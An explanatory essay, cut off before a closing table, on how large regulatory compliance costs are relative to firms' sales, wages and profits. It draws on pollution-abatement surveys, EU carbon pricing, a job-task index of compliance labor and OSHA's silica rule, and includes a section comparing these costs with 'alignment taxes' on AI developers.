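# How large regulatory compliance costs are relative to firms' costs and margins, and what that implies for alignment taxes

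## Choosing what to count and what to divide it by

Regulatory compliance costs are what firms spend or lose because of a rule, beyond what they would have spent or lost without it. Rules on pollution, workplace safety, wages and record-keeping all impose them. The United States began a regular survey of manufacturers' pollution-control spending in 1973, and economists have argued ever since about whether such costs drive factories abroad. The practical question is how large a cost must be before a firm that bears it loses business to rivals that don't, or moves to where those rivals are. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face a version of this question, because a developer that pays to make its systems safe may have to compete with one that does not.

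Compliance costs are usually expressed as a cost share, the cost divided by a total such as the firm's sales. The analyst chooses what to count and what to divide it by, and those choices can change the percentage more than tenfold. When the total is sales, the share for pollution control in American manufacturing averages less than 1 percent, which makes relocation look unlikely.

### The cost and its baseline

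The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy states, publishes a manual for officials who estimate compliance costs. OECD (2014) counts staff time, overheads, equipment, materials and outside services, along with the time a firm spends working out what a new rule requires. The manual also covers the government's enforcement costs, which matter to taxpayers but don't affect where a firm builds its next plant unless the government recovers them through fees.

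A rule's cost is only the part of this spending above the baseline, which is what firms would have spent without the rule. In the OECD's worked example, 1,000 firms already send an agency four reports a year at $200 each, and a new rule raises the number to twelve. The firms then spend $2.4m a year on reports, but the rule costs them $1.6m because they would have spent the other $800,000 anyway.

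A baseline must also be a forecast, because markets and habits change even without regulation. Circular A-4 contains the White House's instructions to US agencies on regulatory analysis. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), both the 2003 text and the proposed 2023 revision advise agencies to forecast what would happen without the regulation, allowing for changes in the market and for how far firms already comply. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines* adds that an agency should support the forecast with its own data or published research.

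Nobody observes that world, though, and estimating it is harder than the reporting example suggests. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, point out that some firms would control pollution even without a law, to limit lawsuits, keep on good terms with their neighbors or protect their image. Whether to include that spending in the baseline is a judgment call. New equipment raises a similar problem. A filter at the end of a pipe is plainly an environmental expense, but a new furnace may emit less and also make better steel, and the company official who fills in the survey has to decide how much of its cost to count as environmental. The OECD's remedy is to report both the gross cost of the equipment and a net cost that leaves out what the firm would have bought anyway.

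Errors in estimates of compliance costs need not cancel out. The OECD warns that officials tend to consult the best-run firms, which makes existing practice look better than it is and the rule look cheaper. A regulator who wants the rule adopted also benefits from a low estimate, while firms asked about a rule they dislike have an incentive to overstate its cost.

### Spending once, every year, or to get in

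An invented plant that ships $100m of goods a year makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It spends $54m on materials, $16m on wages and $2m on energy, which are roughly the average American plant's shares of shipments according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*. We assume that it makes a profit of $8m before any pollution-control cost, and that the remaining $20m covers wear on equipment, interest and taxes other than those on profit. Running its pollution controls costs $0.62m a year, in line with the 0.62 percent of shipments that Jaffe and colleagues give for US manufacturing in 1991.

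That $0.62m is a yearly operating cost. It recurs for as long as the plant runs, and the owner can escape it by closing or moving. One-off capital spending behaves differently. Suppose the rule also forces the plant to buy a $2m scrubber, a device that strips pollutants from exhaust gas. In the year of purchase the compliance cost is $2.62m, or 2.6 percent of shipments; a year later it is back to 0.62 percent. Neither figure describes the burden over the life of the machine. Analysts therefore spread the purchase over its useful life, and the OECD reprints the formula that British officials use:

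annual cost = present value of the cost ÷ a, where a = ((1 + r) / r) × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t)

Here r is the discount rate, which reflects that money spent now costs more than money spent later, and t is the number of years. At 7 percent over ten years, a is about 7.5 and the scrubber costs $0.27m a year, which brings the plant's total to $0.89m, or 0.89 percent of shipments. The scrubber would cost $0.23m a year at 3 percent over ten years, or $0.18m at 7 percent over twenty years. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, so a published cost share that includes equipment depends partly on an accountant's choice of r and t.

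Spreading the cost also hides the fact that the plant cannot, by relocating, recover what it spent on the scrubber, except for the machine's resale value. Capital costs therefore mostly affect decisions not yet made, such as where to build the next plant or whether to refit an old one.

A fixed cost of entry is money a firm must spend before it is allowed to sell anything, such as the cost of a license or the testing required for safety approval. It stays the same however much the firm sells. A fixed cost of $1m equals 1 percent of one year's shipments for the $100m plant, but 20 percent for a newcomer that expects to ship $5m. An established firm has already paid and may even welcome the barrier. The newcomer may never open, and its costs from the rule would then be missing from any survey of working plants.

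The scrubber and the license can now drop out of the example, which leaves the $0.62m a year.

### Five denominators for one plant

The same $0.62m yields five quite different percentages.

| Denominator | The plant's total | $0.62m as a share | What the share is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of shipments | $100m | 0.62% | Finding the price rise that would recover the cost |
| Total production cost | $92m | 0.67% | Comparing the rule with other costs that vary by location |
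| Value added | $44m | 1.4% | Comparing industries that buy in different amounts of material |
| Wage bill | $16m | 3.9% | Judging rules that mainly take up staff time |
| Profit | $8m | 7.8% | Seeing what owners lose if prices cannot rise |

Dividing a cost's share of shipments by another quantity's share of shipments gives the cost as a share of that quantity. Wages are 16 percent of shipments, so a cost equal to 0.62 percent of shipments is 3.9 percent of wages (0.62 percent ÷ 0.16).

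Shipments, the sales value of what a plant sends out in a year, are the usual denominator in US manufacturing data. The figure is easy to obtain and hard to dispute, but it includes the cost of everything the plant bought from other firms. If a plant with $100m in shipments spends $85m on materials and energy, only $15m comes from its own activity. The same $0.62m compliance cost would be 4.1 percent of that $15m but only 0.62 percent of shipments. Value added corrects for this by subtracting purchased materials, energy and services. (The 4.1 percent assumes that the plant buys no services; buying some would lower its value added and raise the share.) Value added can also be summed across industries without counting the same steel twice, once at the mill and again at the car factory. Jaffe and colleagues review a study of imports from Mexico that divides abatement costs by value added.

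Total production cost is the best denominator for studying where firms locate, because a firm choosing between two sites compares everything it would pay at each. Jaffe and colleagues use it to argue that differences between countries in environmental costs are trivial next to differences in labor costs and productivity.

The wage bill is the natural base for rules that mainly require staff time. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper, estimates that tasks related to regulation accounted for 4.2 percent of US wages in 2024, up from 4.0 percent in 2012. That percentage is nearly seven times 0.62 percent, but 4.2 percent of this plant's wages is $0.67m, almost exactly what it spends on pollution control. Most of the gap between the two percentages therefore comes from the denominator, although they also differ in scope, since the wage share covers only labor but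 includes all regulation across the whole economy.

Owners care about profit, but it is the worst of the five denominators because margins swing from year to year for reasons unrelated to regulation. The plant's profit margin, its profit as a percentage of sales, is 8 percent before the abatement cost and 7.38 percent after it, if the plant cannot raise its prices. Figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2025) imply that American manufacturing corporations kept about 12.3 percent of sales as after-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025, up from 9.3 percent a year before. At those margins, the plant's $0.62m cost would have fallen from 6.7 percent of profit to 5.0 percent, a drop of a quarter, with no change in the rule, the cost or the sales. The assumed 8 percent margin is somewhat low by recent standards, so the burden on profit looks heavier than it would at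 the average manufacturing corporation.

"Profit" is also ambiguous. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026) puts manufacturers' income from operations at $198.9bn for the last quarter of 2025, while U.S. Census Bureau figures put the same firms' income after tax at $241.4bn. Income after tax is higher because these corporations earn a good deal outside their main business. A given compliance cost is therefore a larger share of operating income, which makes operating income the better denominator for a critic of a rule.

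Advocates can truthfully make the same rule look expensive or cheap. An industry lobbyist can say that it takes nearly 8 percent of the plant's profit, while a defender can say that it adds 62 cents to every hundred dollars of goods. If the plant did buy the scrubber, the lobbyist can cite that year alone and report that compliance took a third of profit. The defender can choose a larger baseline, so that much of the spending counts as something the firm would have done anyway. Official data also allow a choice between a large figure and a small one. In 1991, by the figures in Jaffe and colleagues, pollution control absorbed 7.5 percent of US manufacturers' new capital spending, and its operating costs equaled 0.62 percent of their shipments.

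Surveys of business opinion do not settle which figure is fair. In more than 80 percent of the countries that the OECD surveyed in 2025, business organizations placed regulation among their three most serious challenges, more than twice the share that named taxation or finding staff. This can be consistent with a cost of 62 cents per hundred dollars, because the respondents were ranking all regulation together and a ranking does not measure the size of a cost. The ranking may also reflect costs, such as delay and uncertainty, that never appear as an expense.

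### The difference from what rivals pay

A firm's competitive disadvantage depends on how much more it pays than its rivals, which none of the five percentages measures. If every producer of a good pays the same $0.62m per $100m of shipments, none of them gains on the others. They may all raise prices and sell somewhat less, but the rule gives none of them a reason to move. If a foreign rival of the same size pays only $0.50m, the plant's disadvantage is $0.12m, which is 0.12 percent of shipments and 1.5 percent of profit.

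Jaffe and colleagues point out that the effect of a country's regulatory costs on its trade also depends on the costs that other countries impose. They reproduce figures for 1990 that put spending on pollution control at 1.4 percent of national output in the United States, 1.6 percent in West Germany and 1.0 percent in France. These are totals for whole economies, so they are only a rough guide to what firms paid, but they give no reason to think that pollution control costs put an American manufacturer at a disadvantage if its main competitors were German. Competitors in poorer countries generally faced laxer rules and lower costs, but how much lower is mostly unknown, because few governments kept comparable records. Even identical limits on emissions can cost different amounts if one country prescribes the equipment and another lets each firm choose how to comply.

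Analysts often use the whole domestic cost in place of the gap because they lack data on the rivals. This can overstate the gap but cannot understate it, unless regulation saves the rivals money, so the plant's true handicap is between zero and $0.62m. A small cost share is therefore stronger evidence against relocation than it first appears, provided that the $0.62m includes everything the rule costs the plant.

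### Why the question reaches AI

An alignment tax is the extra money, staff time, computing power, delay or lost performance that an aligned AI system involves compared with an equally capable unaligned one. An aligned system is one that does what its developers and users intend.

An alignment tax is defined like a compliance cost, with the unaligned system in place of the no-rule baseline. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most people in the field expect something in between, where the size of the tax matters because of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, describes the worry that unaligned AIs will outcompete aligned ones. *Distinguishing three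 alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. Such standards would work by closing the cost gap between rivals, however large the cost itself was.

The same essay measures lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it, and suggests that even a 10 percent tax of this kind might be prohibitive. A developer 10 percent more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run, since people who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. The essay presents this as a judgment about how customers would behave. For the $100m plant, a 10 percent increase in production costs would add $9.2m a year, about fifteen times its abatement cost and more than its profit. AI researchers look to ordinary firms because manufacturers have faced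 something similar. For half a century, rules have raised costs for some plants but not for their competitors, and there are records of what the plants paid and where production went.

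## Reading the records of environmental compliance costs

The most complete of these records is the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey, in which the US Census Bureau asked factories what they spent on controlling pollution. Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2004), in *PACE Survey*, call it the only comprehensive source of actual abatement costs in the United States. The 0.62 percent of shipments assumed for the $100m plant comes from this survey.

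### How the survey works

For 2005 the U.S. Census Bureau sampled about 20,000 manufacturing plants, each with at least 20 employees. The law requires plants to respond, and about 75 percent did. *A Change of PACE* (Becker and Shadbegian 2004) explains that the Bureau left out clothing makers because they mostly rent their premises and the landlord generally deals with the waste. The Bureau left out smaller plants because they had made up more than 10 percent of the early samples but accounted for only about 2 percent of the spending. Each form covers one plant, so head-office spending counts only if the head office bills the plant for it.

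Plants are supposed to report only incremental costs on the form, meaning the environmental part of a larger bill. The instructions give the example of a plant that spends $8m on exhaust equipment for a dryer. Of this, $1.8m is for a device that separates the dried material from the air, which the dryer would need even without environmental rules. The plant reports the other $6.2m, which is for a filter to catch the particles still in the air and a stack to release the exhaust, both needed to meet air-quality standards.

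The survey counts spending whose primary purpose is to control pollution, whether or not a law requires it. Ross and colleagues describe the intended baseline as what a plant would have spent if it had made no effort to control pollution. This is lower than what plants would spend without rules, because some would control pollution voluntarily, so the survey overstates compliance costs in this respect.

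Other instructions lower the reported costs. Plants must leave out equipment bought to raise profits, even if it also reduces pollution. They also leave out spending on worker safety, habitat protection and interest on loans for abatement equipment. They report site cleanup, permit fees and product redesign separately, outside the main totals. Redesign matters a good deal to oil refineries, which had to buy equipment to take sulfur out of gasoline. In a pilot survey, 75 percent of refineries reported capital spending of this kind, according to Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian (2008), in *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey*.

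Gallaher and colleagues also describe how plants arrived at their answers. Before the 2005 survey, an economist and an engineer visited 18 plants that had filled in a trial version of the form. None had an accounting system dedicated to environmental costs. Capital projects were fairly easy to identify because accountants often code each project by purpose. But for operating costs, the environmental manager had to use judgment to pick items out of the general accounts.

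Most respondents understood what an incremental cost was. Several that bought low-sulfur fuel, for example, reported only how much more it cost than ordinary fuel. Respondents had trouble with purchases that served two purposes. One manufacturer did not know whether to report the more accurate spray guns it had installed, which saved coating material and also reduced fumes.

The visitors found no sign that plants were inflating their costs, and plants that were unsure of a figure often left it out. This is mildly reassuring about industry bias, but the 18 plants had volunteered and may have been more careful than most.

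Ross and colleagues report that about 57 percent of the data fields in older surveys, from 1988 to 1992, were blank, and that the published totals treated every blank as zero. Many of the plants that left blanks may have had nothing to report, but some surely skipped a hard question. Sampling error is minor compared with such problems. The Census Bureau puts the standard error of total operating costs in 2005 at 2 percent of the estimate.

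### A series with two breaks

The survey ran every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and then the Census Bureau dropped it for budgetary reasons. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, ended its own analysis of pollution-control spending at the same time. It had more urgent priorities, according to its explanation quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection*.

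The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then paid for a survey covering 1999, but its form was so different that the results do not continue the old series. Becker and Shadbegian list the changes. The new survey counted only treatment as "abatement", which had previously also included preventing, recycling and disposing of pollution. Operating costs no longer included depreciation, the yearly wear on equipment. The sample now included small plants and clothing makers, and the "all industries" total covered mines and power stations as well as factories.

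Comparing the published totals therefore suggests a collapse that did not happen. Ross and colleagues put manufacturers' capital and operating spending at about $27bn a year for 1990 to 1994 and about $15bn for 1999. Becker and Shadbegian adjusted for the changes as best they could and still found a 27 percent fall between 1994 and 1999. Spending fell by 60 percent in the petroleum industry but rose at steel mills and pulp mills. Becker and Shadbegian suspect that much of the decline came from the survey's unclear instructions, limited checking of answers and cautious estimates for missing ones. The 1999 figures are best left out of any trend.

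For 2005, EPA returned to definitions close to those of 1994, so the two years are roughly comparable. EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* reports that, in 2005 dollars, operating costs fell from $24.7bn to $20.7bn and capital spending from $10.0bn to $5.9bn. The operating costs of controlling air pollution rose by 6 percent, while those for water and solid waste each fell by 28 percent. The true decline was probably a little steeper, because the 2005 form asked plants to include employee benefits in labor costs and earlier forms had not.

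The decline may mean that compliance became cheaper, but total spending would also fall if the plants with the highest costs closed or moved abroad. Jaffe and colleagues note that a firm that shuts a plant because of a new rule adds nothing to the usual estimates of compliance cost.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs & Expenditures Survey* lists 2005 as the last year covered, and EPA's account, last updated in February 2025, mentions no later survey and no work on a new one. The best American data are two decades old, so the claim that pollution control costs American manufacturers less than 1 percent of sales today is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

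### What each industry paid

The table shows the 1991 shares from Jaffe and colleagues beside shares calculated from the Census Bureau's totals for 2005. The Bureau changed its industry classification between the two surveys, so small changes in the shares mean little.

| Industry | Operating cost as share of shipments, 1991 | Same, 2005 | Abatement as share of capital spending, 1991 | Same, 2005 |
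|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 0.62% | 0.44% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Petroleum and coal products | 1.80% | 0.79% | 24.8% | 15.8% |
| Primary metals | 1.51% | 1.14% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chemicals | 1.38% | 0.86% | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Paper | 1.27% | 1.10% | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Fabricated metals | 0.54% | 0.26% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.44% | 0.25% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Furniture | 0.34% | 0.16% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

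Pollution control costs vary widely around the average. In 1991, refineries spent about five times as large a share of the value of their shipments on running pollution controls as furniture factories did. Petroleum and chemicals together accounted for 43 percent of manufacturing's pollution control operating costs in 2005 but only 23 percent of its shipments. A study of relocation across all of manufacturing will therefore mostly cover plants that have little reason to move because of these costs.

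The same spread distorts comparisons between places. In 2005, abatement costs were 1.1 percent of shipments in Louisiana and 0.2 percent in Colorado. Louisiana has many refineries and chemical plants, so its higher share does not show that its rules were stricter. To compare the rules, an analyst has to compare plants in the same industry.

The capital shares are much higher than the operating shares, but they have a much smaller denominator. American manufacturers' capital spending in 1991 equaled only 3.5 percent of their shipments, so the 7.5 percent of it that went to pollution control was 0.26 percent of shipments. In petroleum, pollution control took a quarter of the capital budget, or 0.93 percent of shipments. Adding the industry's operating costs for pollution control brings the total to about 2.7 percent of shipments. This is large enough to matter in an industry that sells a standard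 product, particularly since some plants pay more than the industry average.

Capital spending is also irregular. Six of the 18 plants that Gallaher and colleagues visited had bought no abatement equipment that year, while the electric utilities among them reported about $50m for new systems to clean their exhaust gases. An industry's capital share in a single year therefore depends partly on which compliance deadlines fell in that year.

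Operating shares fell in every industry in the table, but spending did not necessarily fall. In the survey's figures, operating costs for all manufacturing rose by 16 percent between 1991 and 2005, before adjusting for inflation since 1992, while shipments rose by 63 percent. The effect is clearest in petroleum, where refiners' abatement costs rose by 28 percent but the value of their shipments almost tripled, largely because oil became more expensive. A refiner's cost share can therefore halve without any change in its equipment or the rules it must follow.

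### Figures that seem to clash

Published summaries of the same period give different averages. Jaffe and colleagues report an average of 0.62 percent of shipments from the survey, but also cite an EPA average of about 2 percent of production cost. Dividing by shipments rather than production cost explains almost none of the gap, since the two totals differ by only 8 percent for the invented plant.

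The larger figure most likely comes from EPA's estimate for the whole economy, which was about $125bn in 1990, or 2.1 percent of national output. That estimate covers much more than factories. In a separate count of national pollution-control spending for 1990, which Jaffe and colleagues reproduce, business paid 61 percent, governments paid 23 percent for their own abatement (for example at sewage works), and households paid 11 percent. EPA also spreads the cost of equipment over its life at an interest rate of 7 percent, while for equipment the 0.62 percent includes only depreciation on what plants already own.

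Most of the gap closes when manufacturers' spending is measured in a similar way to EPA's figure. Adding capital spending to operating costs raises the 1991 share from 0.62 to 0.88 percent of shipments, close to the average of 0.9 percent that Ross and colleagues give for 1990 to 1994. EPA's figure is a share of national output, which measures value added, so manufacturers' spending must also be expressed as a share of value added. If value added is 44 percent of shipments, as at the invented plant, 0.88 percent of shipments is 2.0 percent of value added.

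The near match with EPA's 2.1 percent is partly luck, because EPA's total includes households and governments, but it does show that the two sources do not seriously conflict. For someone comparing factory sites, the relevant share of production cost in 1991 was about 1 percent. That figure is slightly too high, because operating costs already include depreciation, so adding spending on new equipment counts some spending twice.

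The figures for the costliest industries in 2005 also conflict. The World Resources Institute calculates that pollution control cost the top ten industries roughly 3 percent of shipments, but the table, which uses the same survey, has paper, metals and petroleum at about 1 percent. Adding capital spending does not reconcile the figures, because it brings paper, the highest of the broad industries, to only 1.5 percent.

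The most likely explanation is that the Institute used narrower categories. The Census Bureau publishes figures for detailed industries as well as for the broad groups in the table, and a broad group mixes dirty processes with clean ones. "Paper" includes pulp mills, which boil wood in chemicals, but also factories that fold paperboard into boxes. Picking the ten narrow industries with the highest costs gives a higher figure than averaging whole groups. The 3 percent figure better indicates where relocation might occur, but the 1 percent figure is more useful for estimating how much of the economy it could affect.

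### Comparing countries

Relocation depends on how costs differ between countries, and the records of those differences are much weaker. The most convenient comparison was published in March 2015 by the research foundation of an American industry group, the Manufacturers Alliance for Productivity and Innovation (MAPI). In it, Daniel Meckstroth compared the United States with eight large trading partners. He put American manufacturers' pollution control costs in the previous year at $24.6bn, nearly double Japan's total and nearly triple Germany's, according to Manufacturing.net's *Study: U.S. Manufacturers Paid More For Pollution Control* (2015). Canada and Korea each spent about a sixth as much as the United States, according to MHL News' *U.S. Manufacturers Spend More on Pollution Abatement than Global Counterparts* (2015).

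Those comparisons mostly reflect how much the United States manufactures. American costs were 1.2 percent of manufacturing value added, the same as in Japan and slightly below Germany and Korea. Canada had the highest share, at 2.2 percent, and Mexico the lowest, at 0.8 percent. On these figures, an American factory would have had no reason to move to Canada to escape pollution-control costs. The gap with Mexico was 0.4 percent of value added. At the invented plant's ratio of value added to shipments, that is about 0.18 percent of shipments, or $180,000 a year on shipments of $100m.

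No PACE survey had covered any year after 2005, so MAPI's American figure must involve some estimation. It is at least plausible, since at the same ratio the operating costs in the 2005 survey equal about 1 percent of value added, and MAPI also counted the control of greenhouse gases. One might expect an industry group to choose assumptions that make American costs look high, so its finding that the United States was in the middle of the range is more credible.

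More seriously, the study omitted China because Meckstroth considered its data unreliable. China was then the second-largest trading partner of the United States and a much more obvious destination for polluting industry than Germany or Japan. The countries firms would be most likely to move to tend to have the worst data.

Even among rich countries, how officials count compliance costs can affect the differences between reported figures more than what firms actually pay. The OECD's whole-economy figures for 1990 put the United States between France, which had the lowest share of the five countries compared, and West Germany, which had the highest. EPA's own figure for the United States that year was 0.7 percentage points higher than the OECD's, a difference slightly larger than the gap between France and West Germany. A small gap between two countries in such figures is therefore not evidence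 that one has stricter rules.

### Carbon pricing as the larger case

Most pollution rules make a plant pay for reducing its emissions but let it release what remains for free. Under a carbon price, the plant also pays for what remains, so the price can cost a heavy emitter far more than the figures above. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations, large factories and other emitters to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments give some allowances away and sell others, and firms can trade them.

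In *Firm competitiveness and the European Union emissions trading scheme*, Chan, Li and Zhang (2013) studied power, cement and steel companies from 2001 to 2009. They estimated that the trading scheme raised power companies' material costs, which include fuel, by 5 to 8 percent, and found no measurable rise for cement or steel companies. Support schemes for renewable energy that ran at the same time may account for part of the increase.

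Material costs are a narrower base than shipments, so the percentage must be converted before it can be compared with the PACE figures. Materials and energy make up 56 percent of the invented plant's shipments. A rise of 5 to 8 percent would cost that plant between $2.8m and $4.5m a year, or roughly five to seven times its $0.62m abatement cost. This gives only a sense of scale, because a power company's accounts differ from the plant's. Power companies also face little competition from outside Europe, and their revenue rose along with their costs.

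For manufacturers, the burden depends on three quantities:

annual cost = (emissions − free allowances) × allowance price

A hypothetical European plant has annual shipments of €100m, makes a profit of €8m and emits 100,000 tonnes a year. At €70 per allowance, roughly the price in 2024 and 2025, it would pay €7m without free allowances, which is 7 percent of shipments and most of its profit. If it received 80,000 free allowances, it would pay €1.4m, or 1.4 percent of shipments. Each €10 rise in the allowance price would add €1m to its bill without free allowances, but only €0.2m with them.

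Steel is more exposed to the carbon price. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost €140 at €70 a tonne. If the steel sells for €700 a tonne, that is 20 percent of the price. Free allowances for four-fifths of the emissions would reduce it to 4 percent. This may be why Chan, Li and Zhang found no effect for steel and cement, since producers in both industries received most of their allowances free during those years.

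A low cost share under the trading system therefore reflects free allowances as much as the price of carbon. In 2023 the EU adopted a schedule to phase out free allowances for producers of steel, cement, aluminum and fertilizer by 2034, while phasing in a charge on the carbon emitted in making imports of the same goods. The import charge narrows the cost gap between European and foreign producers only within Europe. In other markets, a European steelmaker may still have to compete with producers who pay nothing for their emissions.

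## Estimating the cost of labor, safety and paperwork rules

No US government survey comparable to PACE covers labor, safety and paperwork rules. One reason is that pollution control usually involves equipment, which accountants can code by purpose, while record-keeping rules mostly take up the time of people who also do other work. Payroll records show a manager's salary but not the hours she spent preparing for an inspection.

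Rules also overlap. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, proposed a tighter limit on silica dust, manufacturers objected that the changes would also create administrative costs under air-quality rules, according to OSHA's *Summary of Major PRA-related Public Comments from FEA Chapter V*. An accountant could reasonably assign those costs to either the silica rule or the air-quality rules.

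Officials and economists therefore rely on indirect evidence. Agencies forecast what a rule will cost before they issue it, and trade bodies ask their members to estimate what they spend. Economists can also infer the cost from the jobs a firm's workers do, and this method gives the broadest estimates.

### Inferring costs from job descriptions

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the percentage of a workplace's wage bill that pays for tasks related to regulation, which they call RegIndex. They combined a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, which records each workplace's employment and wages by occupation, with O*NET, a database that describes what people in each occupation do.

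The researchers began by scoring the tasks in O*NET, which lists 19,636, about 22 per occupation. They searched the task descriptions for "regulation" and its variants, and for 34 looser terms such as "permit", "license" and "compliance". They then removed false matches by hand, such as those where "code" meant computer code, which left 829 tasks. Tasks that mentioned regulation explicitly started with a score of 1, and those with only a looser term started with 0.75. The researchers multiplied this starting score by the fraction of the description that concerned regulation. For example, one task consisted of keeping up with six subjects, including government regulation, so it scored one-sixth.

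Next they averaged each occupation's task scores, giving more weight to more important tasks. They treat the result as the share of working time the occupation spends on regulation. Compliance officers have the highest share at 34.3 percent, lawyers have 20.4 percent, and chefs and head cooks have 13.4 percent, presumably because of food-safety rules.

The last step weights each occupation by what the workplace pays it:

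RegIndex = 100 × (sum of each occupation's score × wages paid to that occupation) ÷ total wages

The average workplace in the sample has 48 employees and pays them a total of $2.09m a year. Suppose one employee is a compliance officer earning $80,000 and another is a health and safety engineer, an occupation with a score of 0.152, earning $90,000. If nobody else does any regulatory work, compliance costs $27,440 for the officer plus $13,680 for the engineer, or about 2.0 percent of wages.

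For the average firm in 2002–14, the index is 1.34 percent on the strictest scoring and 3.33 percent on the loosest, which counts all 829 tasks in full and adds 54 tax-related tasks. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers score ambiguous tasks. Counting those tasks in full more than doubles the estimated hours, while adding the tax-related tasks raises the hours by only about another seventh.

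Federal agencies also estimate how many hours their rules will take, which provides a rough check on RegIndex. Its strict version yields about half as many hours as the agencies' estimates, and its loose version yields 21 percent more. The comparison is imperfect because RegIndex also covers state, local and private rules, but it suggests that the true figure is more likely to be between the strict and loose estimates than far outside them.

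The national total depends on similar choices. Trebbi and colleagues estimate it at $79bn for 2014, using strict scoring and excluding firms whose main business is compliance work, such as law and accounting practices. Including those firms raises the total to $103bn, and also switching to loose scoring raises it to $239bn. According to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, the loose index for the whole economy rose from about 3.5 percent of wages in 2002 to about 3.8 percent in 2014. The 2014 figure is close to the OECD's estimate of 4.0 percent for 2012.

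### From wages to shipments

Wages are 16 percent of shipments at the invented $100m plant, so compliance staff, at 1.34 to 3.33 percent of wages, cost it 0.21 to 0.53 percent of shipments, or $210,000 to $530,000 a year. That covers staff for all rules together, and it is less than the $620,000 the plant spends on running its pollution controls. Some of those staff work on pollution, so adding the two figures would count their wages twice. At a service business where wages are 40 percent of revenue, the same percentages of wages come to 0.5 to 1.3 percent of revenue.

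RegIndex covers only wages. Trebbi and colleagues separately estimated the cost of equipment and tools used in regulatory work, which raises the national total from $239bn to $289bn. They left out outside lawyers and consultants, structures such as reinforced walls, the one-time cost of learning a new rule, and the profit from investments that firms decided not to make.

In a 2014 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, labor made up 68.4 percent of manufacturers' compliance costs, capital 13.4 percent and outside advisers 8.7 percent. If those proportions are right, total compliance spending is about 1.5 times the labor cost, or 0.3 to 0.8 percent of the plant's shipments.

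Forgone output could matter more than any of these. If a safety rule makes a machinist work more slowly, the plant loses production, but RegIndex does not change because the machinist is not performing a "regulatory task." RegIndex therefore measures the cost of paperwork better than the cost of safety rules.

The baseline creates an error in the other direction, because the index counts all the time workers spend on regulatory tasks, including time they would have spent on them without a rule. A good chef, for example, would inspect the kitchen even if no health code existed. Trebbi and colleagues do not estimate how much of the work would disappear without regulation, so even their strict figure may overstate this part of the cost.

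The index responds to changes in the rules. After Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, it rose by 0.42 percentage points at card issuers relative to similar lenders. It fell by 0.52 points at oil and gas producers after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules, and rose by 0.57 points when the government tightened the rules after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. These were major reforms for these industries. At the invented plant, a change of half a percent of wages would be 0.08 percent of shipments, or $80,000 a year.

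Differences between states account for only 0.1 percent of the variation in RegIndex between workplaces, while differences between industries account for 36 percent. But RegIndex captures state differences only when firms hire a different mix of people, because O*NET gives an occupation the same score everywhere. A compliance officer in Vermont counts the same as one in Alabama, even if the Vermont officer has more rules to deal with. A firm might therefore still gain by moving to a state with lighter regulation, despite the 0.1 percent figure.

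### Medium-sized firms pay the largest share

RegIndex peaks at firms with around 500 employees, although people often assume that fixed costs make regulation weigh most heavily on the smallest firms. Trebbi and Zhang report in the published version of *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the index for firms of about this size is 47 percent higher than for the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than for the largest.

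The 2023 version attributes the rise partly to exemptions for small businesses, which firms lose as they grow. Beyond about 500 employees, firms can afford specialists who handle compliance for the whole company, and the share falls again. The paper found no sign that agencies' enforcement explains the pattern, which is weaker in manufacturing than in finance or retail.

This does not show that regulation places little burden on new firms, because the index leaves out the cost of setting up a compliance system and the sample contains only businesses that opened.

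### Forecasting the cost of a safety rule

OSHA has to show that an industry can afford a new safety standard, so it publishes estimates of what the standard will cost as a share of revenue and profit. Its 2016 rule on silica is a good example because both industry groups and unions challenged it in court. Silica dust comes from cutting or crushing stone, sand and concrete, and it causes lung disease and cancer. The rule set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, half the previous limit for foundries.

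The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Brief for Respondents* (2017) explains how OSHA estimated the cost of meeting a new exposure limit for most of general industry, which includes foundries but not construction. If a control such as a ventilation system cost $20,000 and protected four workers, OSHA counted it as $5,000 per worker. It multiplied that by the number of workers whose exposure exceeded the new limit, then compared each industry's annualized cost with its revenue and profit.

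OSHA assumes in its baseline that employers already obey existing rules, so its estimate excludes the cost of meeting the old silica limit and of precautions that employers had already taken voluntarily. For foundries, OSHA had no evidence to separate the cost of reaching the old limit from the cost of going further, so it assigned half the cost of controls to each. A foundry that had ignored the old limit could therefore spend about twice as much on controls as OSHA attributed to the new rule. In its analysis of the proposed rule, OSHA also estimated that 56 percent of affected construction employers already had adequate respirator programs, and it counted no respirator cost for employers who already complied.

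The table gives OSHA's results for the industries at the center of the court case. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the profit margin OSHA used.

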